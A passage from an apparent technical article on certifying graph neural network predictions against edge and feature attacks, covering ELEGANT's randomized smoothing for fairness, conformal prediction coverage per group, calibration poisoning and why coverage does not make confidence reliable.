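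For edges, ELEGANT randomly switches connections on or off. Suppose it switches each possible edge of a vulnerable node with a probability of 20%, and 95% of the noisy graphs pass the check. If an attacker changes one edge, the share that fails can grow at most fourfold, from 5% to 20%, so most graphs still pass. If the attacker changes two edges, the share that fails can reach 65%, so the certificate covers only one changed edge. To protect against feature and edge attacks together, ELEGANT takes the smallest feature budget over all possible versions of the noisy edges.

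Switching 20% of possible edges in a graph of 1,000 people would give each vulnerable client about 200 random connections, which could obscure the real ones. With only 0.1% noise, a certificate for even one edge requires at least 99.95% of the noisy graphs to pass. Whether the guarantee is useful therefore depends on whether the gap is far enough below the limit to stay below it when noise is added.

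Even with a large certified budget, the certificate applies only to the majority of noisy graphs, so the gap in any one of them could still exceed the limit. It does not cover attacks on the training data or changes to nodes outside the vulnerable set. Both gaps depend only on predicted classes, so the certificate does not cover confidence. An attack could also make the model worse for both groups without widening either gap.

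### Coverage under attack and for each group

BinCP and CAS guarantee overall coverage under attack. Group thresholds guarantee coverage in each group when there is no attack, and ELEGANT guarantees a limit on bias in the predicted classes. In 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues left combining robustness and fairness to future work.

In principle, the first two guarantees can be combined. The company would calculate a threshold from each group's calibration accounts, then lower the required probability by the largest change an attack could cause. Each group would have at least 90% coverage on the unaltered data, and the larger prediction sets would maintain that coverage under any attack within the budget. This argument assumes that the attacker cannot change an account's recorded group, which is false if people can hide or misreport their sensitive attribute.

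The sets would often be too large to be useful, because both steps widen them for groups that the model handles badly. Protecting against altered calibration data also raises the minimum group size. The simple defence of moving up one position per altered account needs 19 calibration accounts in a group to maintain a 90% guarantee against one altered account, and 29 against two. An attacker with a few well-placed edges could therefore force the company to return every class for a small group.

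### Why coverage does not make confidence reliable

A company could meet every coverage target and still have badly calibrated confidence. In a two-class task, multiplying all logits by ten pushes most confidence values close to 100%. The order of the nonconformity scores stays the same, so every prediction set is unchanged once the company recomputes the threshold.

Even with 90% coverage overall, sets that contain only one class can be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose 600 of 1,000 accounts get both classes and 400 get one. The 600 two-class sets always contain the true class, so only 300 of the 400 single-class sets need to be right for 90% coverage. A company that acted automatically on the single-class sets could be wrong a quarter of the time. It should first measure the accuracy of those sets within each group and on simulated attacks.
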